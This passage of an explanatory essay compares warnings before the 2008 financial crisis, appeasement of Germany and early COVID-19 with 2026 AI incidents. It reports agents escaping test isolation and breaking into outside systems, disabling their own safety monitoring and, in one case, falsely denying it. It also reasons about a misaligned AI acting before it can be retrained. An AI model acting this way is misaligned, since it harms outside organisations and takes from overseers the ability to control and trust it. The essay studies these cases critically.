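The Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that people in charge had "ignored or discounted" the warning signs, including the rapid growth in risky lending and widespread reports of predatory loans. The Federal Reserve could have set stricter standards for mortgages, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made investment banks hold more capital.

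Someone who ignores a warning never weighs it. Someone who disbelieves it has weighed it and judged the danger unlikely, and repeating the warning will not help much. Foote and colleagues think that most investors disbelieved. Their best evidence is a report that analysts at Lehman Brothers published in August 2005, the month of Rajan's speech, with forecasts of what a pool of new subprime loans would lose:

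| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability the analysts gave | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case and two stronger ones | Up 5 percent or more | 80 percent | 1 to 6 percent |
| Pessimistic | None | 15 percent | 11.1 percent |
| Meltdown | Down 5 percent | 5 percent | 17.1 percent |

House prices fell even faster than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 the expected loss on loans of this kind was about 22 percent. The analysts had understood well what a fall in prices would do, but they considered it improbable. Weighting each of their forecasts by its probability gives an expected loss of roughly 3 to 7 percent, close to what earlier subprime deals had usually lost, so by their own figures the securities were a reasonable purchase.

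Falling house prices in 2006 should have raised that 5 percent estimate. But well into 2007, analysts at JPMorgan still expected the decline to be temporary. People who are sure that prices always recover see a dip as almost as likely in normal times as before a crash, so a dip barely changes their estimate of the risk.

The pattern of gains and losses also suggests that insiders believed in the boom. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had invested their own money in the two hedge funds that failed. John Paulson, who made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities, had no previous experience with mortgages. He based his bet on public figures showing that house prices would have to fall by almost 40 percent to return to their long-run trend.

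Cheng and colleagues used insiders' own home purchases and sales to test whether they had expected a crash. They drew 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. They used public records to trace each person's property deals from 2000 to 2010. Managers who expected a crash should have sold houses during the boom, or at least avoided buying more.

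Cheng and colleagues found little sign of either. In 2005 the managers made about 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive replacement per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They were also less likely than either group to sell a home without replacing it that year. Over the whole period, the managers' buying and selling left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000, and their shortfall was 2.7 percentage points larger than the analysts'. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, although the sellers are the people most often accused of knowing the truth.

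The gap between the managers and the lawyers was mostly too small to rule out chance, so the safer reading is that the managers were no wiser than other well-paid people. The managers had received larger pay rises than the analysts, which might explain some of the purchases, although there was little evidence that they bought more cautiously relative to their incomes. The records could not show whether any of the managers had bet against housing in other ways, and the sample left out top executives.

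The Commission also found dishonesty in the industry, where some firms sold securities they knew to be defective. But a trader can know that a particular loan is bad and still expect rising prices to cover the loss. People also differed in what they disbelieved. Investors considered a national fall in house prices and thought it unlikely. Regulators had reports of abusive lending and did little, which is closer to ignoring a warning than disbelieving it. Bear Stearns apparently never considered a run on repos in the form it took.

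The Commission could still be right that the crisis was avoidable, because even a regulator who thought a crash unlikely could have justified stricter capital rules. Suppose the rules would have averted $2 trillion of losses. At a 5 percent chance, they would have been worth up to $100 billion. The Lehman analysts gave that 5 percent chance to a fall in prices, and a full banking panic was less likely, but even at 1 percent the rules would have been worth $20 billion. Foote and colleagues similarly recommend making housing finance robust enough to survive a large change in prices, since nobody can reliably predict when a bubble will burst.

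### The AI incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It did not know who was responsible until OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

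OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The models were taking tests of hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, shared what they learned and broke into outside systems to find help with the tests.

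OpenAI had partial warnings, but they were spread among different people, as in Washington in 1941. In late May one team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which security staff repaired before allowing testing to resume. The leaders who handled that repair did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

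OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". It is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate to defeat technical controls and harm outsiders without human direction. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorised, but the attack continued. The breach is weak evidence that the agents wanted power or independence. Of the test problems they discussed with one another, 93 percent had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so the agents appear to have been stuck and looking for a way to pass. They also got in each other's way. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked down the main model, so on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, the episode was probably a deviation rather than a loss of control.

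On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by its other models or agents, and Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) observed that the company presented the breach as an isolated event. This resembles the view in 2007 that the Bear Stearns funds were "relatively unique". Either statement could be sincere and still be weak evidence that there were no other cases, because people had not yet looked hard for them.

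By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The trouble was therefore not confined to one episode, but a list of failures doesn't show how often agents misbehave. In two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The motive is disputed, but any false denial makes an agent's own account less useful as evidence.

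Anthropic, another leading AI developer, searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

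Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Researchers had restarted the most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its attack and edited what it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

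Anthropic's assessment also found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is reassuring, but few of those transcripts would have involved a model that had been told to attack something and was accidentally connected to the internet. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

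The more likely these incidents are if a loss of control is coming, compared with if it isn't, the more they should raise estimates of that risk. They would be quite likely if it were coming, but also fairly likely if capable agents were merely careless and engineers went on to fix the problem. Nobody has measured the ratio between these two likelihoods. If it were two to one, a prior of 5 percent would rise to a little under 10 percent. Multiplying the odds by this ratio once for each incident would be wrong, because the incidents are not independent. The same outside partner built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models misbehaved. A similar failure at a second company adds more evidence than a fourth failure in the same partner's tests, though the two companies' models may also share weaknesses.

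OpenAI and Anthropic have acted on the warning. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training, and both companies tightened the isolation of their test systems and improved their monitoring, which is a small burden compared with a serious breach. It is harder to anticipate which danger will arrive. Bear Stearns had taken precautions against a different danger from the one it faced, and Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a test that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was a simulation and that it was real. It has since added one, and it expects that other gaps remain.

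## Contested interpretation: the appeasement of Germany, 1933 to 1939

Contested interpretation is disagreement among informed people about what the same evidence shows. British governments in the 1930s had plenty of information about Germany, much of it from the newspapers, and informed people still drew opposite conclusions from it. Before the financial crisis, by contrast, nobody had a full picture of how exposed the banks were.

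The argument was over appeasement, the policy of answering Germany's grievances with concessions in the hope of avoiding war. It failed in September 1939, when Germany invaded Poland and Britain declared war. Until March 1939, people who trusted Hitler could explain almost everything he had done, though they look foolish now that the outcome is known.

### Facts, aims and action

Suppose a tenant stops paying rent. The two owners of the house may disagree about the facts (did the money get lost at the bank?), the tenant's aims (is he short of cash this month, or does he intend never to pay again?) or what to do (should they give him more time or go to court?).

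Bank records can settle the question of fact. The tenant's aims are harder to establish, because either way he misses payments and promises to pay. The owners need to see him do something that fits only one explanation. Even if they agree that he will never pay, one of them may want to wait because a court case is expensive.

These disputes are hard to separate, because dread of war gave the British a motive for believing that Germany's aims were limited. In 1937, British planners expected German bombing to kill about 600,000 people in Britain in the first two months of a war, roughly ten times as many as it killed there in all of the Second World War.

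### What Hitler did, and how people explained it

The main dispute in Britain was about whether Hitler's aims were limited. Some believed he wanted to undo the Treaty of Versailles, the harsh peace of 1919, and bring German speakers into one state, while others believed he wanted to dominate Europe and would keep taking whatever he could.

In *Mein Kampf*, published in 1925 and 1926, Hitler called for Germany to seize land in Russia and the states on its border, which supported the view that his aims were unlimited. In April 1933 Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, summarised the book for London and warned that Hitler would profess peace while he rearmed, so that he could deal with his opponents one at a time. The usual reply was that Hitler had begun the book in prison as a failed revolutionary, and that holding office would make him more cautious.

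The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned a German air force. Germany broke both limits in secret. By February 1934 British officials knew enough about this for a committee of senior officials and service chiefs to name Germany the "ultimate potential enemy". In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription. He also exaggerated the air force's strength, telling two visiting British ministers that it had already caught up with Britain's. Germany only wanted the same right to arms as its neighbours on the limited reading, but was building the army it needed for conquest on the unlimited one.

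In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had barred them from. The force was small, but French generals greatly overestimated its size. Hitler offered France and Belgium non-aggression pacts on the same day. Many people in Britain felt the Germans were only walking into their own back garden. But the move let Germany fortify its western border, which would make it much harder for France to help any country Germany attacked in the east.

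Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. The Austrians spoke German, and many cheered the troops. Hitler then demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived. He said it was his last territorial demand in Europe and that he wanted no Czechs. The region also contained the Czech fortifications, so a leader with unlimited aims would also have demanded it.

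Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, flew to Germany three times that September to negotiate. At the second meeting Hitler rejected terms that met his original demand and insisted on occupying the Sudetenland almost at once. Chamberlain still told his Cabinet that Hitler would not deliberately deceive a man he respected. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, had the same reports and had supported Chamberlain until then, but changed his mind overnight and told the Cabinet that Hitler was dictating terms as if he had won a war. Britain and France nevertheless gave Hitler the Sudetenland at Munich on 30 September, in talks that excluded the Czechs.

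### Why Prague largely settled the matter

On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands. Most people there were Czechs, and Hitler could not claim to be taking back land Germany had lost at Versailles. Two days later Chamberlain asked in a speech whether this was a step towards "an attempt to dominate the world by force". On 31 March he promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence.

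A calculation with invented figures shows why the occupation of Prague had so much more effect than Hitler's earlier moves. Suppose an official starts with a 20 percent belief that Hitler's aims are unlimited. He thinks each of the first three moves was 90 percent likely if the aims are unlimited and 75 percent likely if they are limited. For Prague, he puts those figures at 80 percent and 5 percent.

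| Event | Likelihood if aims are unlimited | Likelihood if aims are limited | Belief in unlimited aims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland, 1936 | 90 percent | 75 percent | 23 percent |
| Austria, 1938 | 90 percent | 75 percent | 26 percent |
| Sudetenland, 1938 | 90 percent | 75 percent | 30 percent |
| Prague, 1939 | 80 percent | 5 percent | 87 percent |

The official has reasoned correctly throughout, yet after three broken or rewritten agreements he still thinks limited aims are more likely. If he made an error, it was in the 75 percent figure. Someone who had taken *Mein Kampf* seriously, or who thought a man with limited aims would have accepted Chamberlain's terms in September, would have used a lower figure and reached the right answer sooner.

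By the time the clear evidence arrived, Czechoslovakia had lost its fortifications and then its army, and Germany had the army's weapons. Three of the ten armoured divisions that Germany sent into France in 1940 used Czech tanks.

Agreement about Germany's aims did not settle how to respond. British military advisers knew that Britain and France could not stop Germany from overrunning Poland, and ministers argued through the summer over whether to ally with the Soviet Union. Germany signed its own pact with the Soviet Union on 23 August 1939. Even with captured German records available, historians did not fully agree on what Germany's aims had been. A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Hitler had taken opportunities as they came and had no timetable for conquest.

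### Wishful thinking or buying time

The traditional account of appeasement, which later influenced the American decisions on Vietnam, is that British leaders believed what they wanted to believe.

*Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that the traditional account is mostly wrong, and that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war in the end. According to the paper, these leaders thought the balance of power had already shifted to Germany by the Rhineland crisis and that British rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade, so they used appeasement to delay the war until then.

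Official advice from the period fits this account. At the end of 1936 Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office and a firm believer in the unlimited reading, wrote that British diplomacy had to hold the situation until at least 1939. In March 1938 the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the army, navy and air force, advised that Britain and its allies could not stop Germany from defeating Czechoslovakia, and that a war might also bring in Italy and Japan. In September General Hastings Ismay, a senior defence official, wrote that if war had to come, Britain would do better to fight it six to twelve months later.

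The air programme gave Britain good reason to wait. At the time of the Munich agreement, the Royal Air Force had about five squadrons of modern Hurricane fighters. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the agreement, later counted 26 squadrons of modern fighters by July 1939 and 47 by July 1940. The few radar stations around the Thames had grown into a chain along the east and south coasts. Britain built about 2,800 aircraft in 1938, compared with Germany's 5,200, and about 7,900 in 1939, compared with Germany's 8,300. In 1940 it built many more than Germany.

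But the advice was too gloomy about 1938. That September, the German air force had concluded that it could not yet wage a decisive air war against Britain. Angry Bear's *On Appeasement*, a review of the historian Tim Bouverie's book, summarises his other objections. Bouverie considers buying time an excuse devised afterwards, notes that Germany armed faster than Britain in 1938 and 1939, and says Chamberlain saw appeasement as a permanent solution and was reluctant to expand rearmament even after Munich. The reviewer shares Bouverie's low opinion of Chamberlain but complains that Bouverie spends only a few paragraphs on the buying-time argument, which needs a full answer.

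The political scientist Christopher Layne takes a position between the two. He argues that Chamberlain wanted an air force large enough to deter Germany from fighting. On this view, Chamberlain was buying time to prevent a war, which would explain why he favoured fighters and resisted paying for a large army.

It is hard to choose between these accounts because they all predict the same decision at Munich. Chamberlain's actions afterwards are better evidence, but they are mixed. His Cabinet gave priority to fighter aircraft in November 1938, which is consistent with expecting war. But he refused to create a ministry for army supplies until April 1939, and his letters to his sister in September 1938 describe Hitler as a man who would keep his word. The most likely explanation is that the military advisers and some officials were buying time while Chamberlain hoped for a settlement. The dispute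 continues, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence*, debated Ripsman and Levy's argument the year after it appeared.

One of Chamberlain's aides later recalled a further reason for the agreement. Chamberlain told him that if Hitler kept his promise, that would be fine, and if he broke it, the Americans would see what kind of man he was. Waiting did win support, for example from South Africa, whose government had planned to stay neutral in a war over the Sudetenland but joined the war in 1939.

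### When waiting pays

If war is certain, waiting helps only if your side's strength grows faster than the enemy's. Suppose Britain and its allies have a strength of 40 and Germany has 60, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so Britain's side has a 40 percent chance. If Britain's side grows by 50 percent over the next year and Germany grows by 20 percent, the strengths become 60 and 72, and Britain's chance rises to 45 percent. If the growth rates are swapped, its chance falls to 35 percent.

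That leaves out what Britain gives up for the delay. Suppose 8 of Britain's 40 points were Czech, and Britain gets its extra year by letting Germany have them. Britain's side then starts from 32 and Germany from 68. With the same favourable growth rates, they reach 48 and about 82, which gives Britain a 37 percent chance. Britain has armed much faster than Germany but is still worse off than if it had fought at once, when its chance was 40 percent. Its side would have to grow by 70 percent to get back to 40 percent.

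It is uncertain whether the actual delay was worth what Britain and France gave up for it. Britain gained a great deal in the air, where it fought for survival in 1940, but France, which had to fight on land, lost the support of roughly 35 Czech divisions. Delay is also worth more if war is not certain, because the danger might pass in the meantime. Someone who held the limited reading could therefore rationally concede much more for time than someone who held the unlimited one.

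### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

War wastes lives and money, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a country called Strongland that has an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. If the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, Strongland can expect 70 from a war and Weakville 10. Any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

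In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that governments can miss such deals because of private information. Each side knows its own strength and has an incentive to misrepresent it, as Hitler did with his air force. Governments can also miss them because of a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them will later have good reason to break it and has no way to bind itself to keep it.

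In a simple two-year example, a declining country and a rising one divide something worth 100 a year. If they fight, each side loses 20, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining country has a 70 percent chance of winning in the first year but only 30 percent in the second.

- If it fights now, it can expect 70 percent of 200, minus 20, which is 120.
- If it waits, a war next year would be worth 30 percent of 100, minus 20, which is 10. The rising country therefore needs to offer it only 10 next year. Even if the rising country hands over the whole 100 this year, the declining country gets just 110.

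So the declining country fights, and the rising country gets 30 percent of 200, minus 20, which is 40. Both would have done better to split each year's 100 so that the declining country got 65 and the rising country 35, for totals of 130 and 70. But both know that next year the rising country could offer only 10 and keep 90.

Fighting now is better for the declining country when 200*p* − 20 is greater than 100 + (100*q* − 20), where *p* is its chance of winning this year and *q* is its chance next year. This simplifies to *p* − *q* > 1 − *p*, so the declining country fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than its rival's present chance. Here the fall is 40 points and the rival's chance is 30 percent. If the declining country began at 60 percent, the fall would be 30 points and the rival's chance 40 percent, and the rising country could offer it enough to prevent a war.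 A slow or small shift in power is therefore much less dangerous than a fast, large one.

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, makes the same point without the arithmetic. The rising state would like to guarantee its restraint, and the declining state would like to accept, but the guarantee is worthless once the rising state is dominant. Even a sincere promise does not help, because it has to bind whoever governs the rising state later.

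Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism operates when what is being negotiated affects future power, and gives Czechoslovakia at Munich as an example. A state that makes such a concession loses the territory and enters the next negotiation in a weaker position.

The commitment problem also limits how much time anyone can gain. If British rearmament was going to reverse the military balance by about 1940, Germany had reason to fight before then. In November 1937, at a secret meeting the British government did not know about, Hitler told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943 to 1945 at the latest, because its advantage would shrink after that.

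### What the AI agents were trying to do

Few people dispute the basic facts of the AI incidents of 2026, but they disagree about what the agents were pursuing. The facts are well established because the companies investigated the incidents and published what they found.

According to ABC News, OpenAI said the two October cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues its task when it should stop or ask. The company also said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. One then took an instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to turn off security alerts. The other removed a monitor so that its program would match a reference version.

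Anthropic was harsher about its own models, which had broken into outside systems during tests, and called their conduct reckless. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. A model that engages in motivated reasoning interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, as critics accuse Chamberlain of doing.

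A third interpretation is that some agents have their own aims and weaken monitoring to protect those aims. So far the incidents are more like the Rhineland than Prague, because each interpretation can explain nearly all the incidents. The equivalent of Prague would be an act that makes no sense as part of any assigned task, such as an agent secretly copying itself to outside computers when the copies didn't help with its work. The false denial by one of OpenAI's agents comes closest. Over-persistence alone would not lead an agent to lie about finished work, but AI models also misreport their actions by mistake, so the denial is much weaker evidence than the occupation of Prague was.

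In another incident, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately connected it to the internet, so the accidental connection that contributed to Anthropic's other four incidents can't explain this one.

The mild interpretation is also less comforting than its counterpart in the 1930s. If Hitler's aims had been limited, he would have stopped once he had the Sudetenland. An agent that pursues its tasks recklessly has no such stopping point, because the next user will give it another task. Engineers would have to fix the recklessness even if the agent had no hidden aim.

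Researchers can investigate an AI's aims in ways that no diplomat could investigate Hitler's. They can restart a model from the middle of an incident and change what it sees, as Anthropic did. OpenAI is building tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may give it confidential information. An outside investigator has less reason than the company to prefer the mild interpretation.

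### Whether to believe the people who warn

A separate argument began on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), so his estimate mainly concerns future systems.

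Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Bryant, 2026, *The Perfect Apocalypse*). He proposed common safety standards and outside evaluators at every leading company, and the heads of rival companies supported a slowdown.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, thinks the alarm serves the companies' interests. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) sets out Sacks's argument that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman want an antitrust exemption so they can form a cartel, and want evaluators who would police their competitors. Sacks adds that both companies have a selfish reason to slow down, because they would face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a major cyberattack. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from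 AI*, similarly calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

Sacks has a point about how much weight the executives' warnings deserve. If a company would warn of danger whether or not it were real, its warning is weak evidence. But his argument about legal claims assumes that the models could enable a major cyberattack, which is a large part of what the executives are warning about. It also doesn't apply well to Coxon, who gave up his job, or to the published incidents, which embarrassed the companies and invited investigation. And venture capitalists gain from light regulation, so Sacks's own claims should get less weight for the same reason.

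Ferguson reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He gives little weight to Coxon and Hubinger, partly because people at Anthropic have talked this way for years and, he says, used to raise money by doing so. He thinks the evidence to take seriously is what the models did in pursuit of their objectives. This is sensible, but the incidents show how present models behave, and Hubinger's estimate depends on how future models will behave.

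Past alarms that proved false are another reason for doubt. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. The interwar example is apt because exaggerated fear of bombing was one reason for giving way to Hitler. But Mueller chose forecasts that failed. A list that also included accurate warnings, such as Rumbold's dispatch of 1933, would give less reason for doubt. No such list could ever include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

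People can also accept the warning and reject the proposed response. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues for taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with China. Sacks's suspicion of a cartel is likewise a reason to design the rules carefully, but it is very little evidence about how dangerous the models are.

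### What conceding to an AI would mean

An AI system can gain power without demanding territory, because people give it passwords, money, permission to act without approval, and the job of checking other AI systems. The hospital group in the earlier story did this. Its reliance on the agents resembles Powell's example of Czechoslovakia because each grant of access made the next refusal harder, though nobody at the hospital group thought of it as a concession.

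A misaligned AI's good behaviour while it was weak would be a poor guide to what it would do later, for the same reason that a rising state's promises are. Developers also replace and retrain their models often, so a promise from one version need not bind the next.

The commitment problem could also work in the other direction. A misaligned system that expected its developers to retrain or replace it would, like the declining country, have a reason to act before it lost the chance. The developers could promise to leave it alone, but that promise would be hard to believe and, if the system's aims were dangerous, unwise to keep.

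Whether delay helps people or the AI depends on what people delay. If they put off confronting a suspect system while it keeps spreading, they make the choice Britain and France made at Munich in 1938, but from a worse position. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months and people's ability to monitor and contain it doubles every year. After one year, capability has quadrupled and safeguards have doubled, so safeguards are half as strong relative to the AI as before.

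Delaying AI development is different because it slows the other side's growth. If capability took eighteen months to double, it would grow by about 59 percent in a year, and safeguards that doubled that year would gain roughly a quarter relative to it. Amodei's proposal would gain time in this way. The gain disappears, however, if safety research depends on better AI and slows down too. If safeguards then took two years to double, they would grow by only 41 percent a year, which is slower than capability even with the slowdown. These rates are invented, and nobody has a common unit for measuring capability and safeguards, but anyone proposing a slowdown should explain what will grow faster in the meantime.

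A slowdown also has to hold up under competition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China.

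Fearon's model applies most directly to the race between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. A country that expected its rival to gain overwhelming power within a year or two would be in much the same position as the declining country in the example. No treaty to share the benefits would be credible unless something could enforce it after the rival gained that power. This would be a war between people over AI, though loss of control could become more likely if fear of falling behind led governments to skip safety checks.

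### Where the comparison with Germany fails

Few people seem to have compared AI loss of control with appeasement. Historians who wrote about AI in 2026 mostly chose other cases. Garton Ash (2026) chose the atomic bomb in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, and Ferguson mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis, the pandemic and a world war. This is understandable, because appeasement and AI loss of control differ in several important ways.

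There may be no single answer to whether AI's aims are limited or unlimited. It made sense to ask what Hitler wanted, because he alone led Germany, kept broadly the same aims for years, and could order an army to pursue them. AI consists of many systems from competing companies, and thousands of copies of a single model may be running at once. A model may also behave differently from one task to the next, and its successor may differ again.

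Hitler had also published his aims in *Mein Kampf*, which those who misjudged him had to explain away. An AI developer can publish the aims it intends a model to have, but whether the model has them is in dispute. A misaligned AI might also hide its aims, which would make its behaviour less reliable evidence of them.

Foreign observers could count German divisions and aircraft, though their counts were sometimes wrong. An AI system's strength depends on its skills, the number of copies running and the access people have given it. Developers have repeatedly discovered skills in their models only after release. The British knew roughly when Germany would be ready for a major war, but a government watching AI might have no comparable estimate.

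The most important difference is that people facing AI can stop a suspect agent early with much less risk. Britain did not build the German army and could not switch it off, and forcing German troops out of the Rhineland would have risked a war. A company that suspends an agent in its first months loses some work and some revenue. Suspending a harmless agent by mistake therefore does little damage at that stage, and there is much less reason to wait for evidence as clear as the German occupation of Prague. Suspension does more damage as hospitals and banks come to depend on the agent, and by the time they cannot operate without it, switching it off may be as hard to order as a march into the Rhineland.

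## Delayed mobilisation: COVID-19 from January to March 2020

Mobilisation means shifting money, people and authority to meet a threat. A government mobilises when it orders millions of masks, moves nurses between hospitals or uses emergency powers to close schools. The response lag is the time between a usable warning and action large enough to matter.

Much of the delay in the 1930s came from an argument about Hitler's aims, which had no equivalent in the COVID-19 pandemic. By late January 2020, scientists had published the genome of the new coronavirus and shown that it spread between people, but most European and American governments did little until March.

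### The parts of a lag

Suppose several people in a town fall ill and a doctor suspects the water. A laboratory takes two days to find bacteria in it (detection). Chemists take three more days to confirm that nobody contaminated the sample (agreement). The council needs a day to order residents to boil their water (decision), and the order takes two days to reach most households (execution), so the total lag is eight days.

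A faster laboratory would not help if the council couldn't meet. But the council could print and distribute sealed notices while the chemists were still checking, which would cut the lag to six days and waste only some paper if the alarm was false.

### What a delay costs

If a threat doubles at a steady rate, it grows during the lag by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

An epidemic that doubles every 3 days grows about 25-fold (2^(14/3)) during a 14-day lag, so 1,000 infections become about 25,000. Shortening the lag by three days halves that figure, whether the government saves the time in laboratory testing or in cabinet decisions.

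Models of the real epidemic imply similar speeds. A review, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, reports a simulation of China by Yang and colleagues. Acting five days earlier would have limited the epidemic to 40,991 cases by the end of April, and acting five days later would have allowed 351,874. This 8.6-fold difference from a ten-day delay implies a doubling time of about 3.2 days. For Germany, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning and colleagues, 2020) estimated an early spreading rate of 0.41 a day and a recovery rate of 0.12, and the difference of 0.29 implies a doubling time of 2.4 days.

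The formula stops working when growth slows, which happens once people start avoiding one another or the virus runs short of people to infect.

### The same calculation for AI

Governments usually need much longer than two weeks to regulate a technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and worries that the first AI policies are at least a year out of step with the technology. If some measure of AI doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a 12-month lag.

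The four-month figure comes from METR, which gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. In a revision of its estimates in January, METR (2026) found that the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth during a 12-month lag |
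|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time depends more on the starting year than on how analysts treat the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that no person had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent.

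METR's older tasks were too short to test the newest models, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

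The number of infections is a closer measure of harm than the length of tasks an AI can complete, because each infection carries roughly the same risk of death as long as hospitals can cope. The harm an AI does also depends on its aims and its access, so being able to complete tasks eight times as long does not make it eight times as harmful. A fairly weak agent that controls a hospital's records could do more damage than a much stronger one that has no passwords.

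Task length is an uneven measure even of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that doubling the time horizon does not double how much work AI can take over.

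The calculation still helps show how out of date a rule will be. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, a law that legislators start writing when AI can complete four-hour tasks, and finish a year later, will apply to systems that can complete 32-hour tasks.

### From the first notice to the lockdowns

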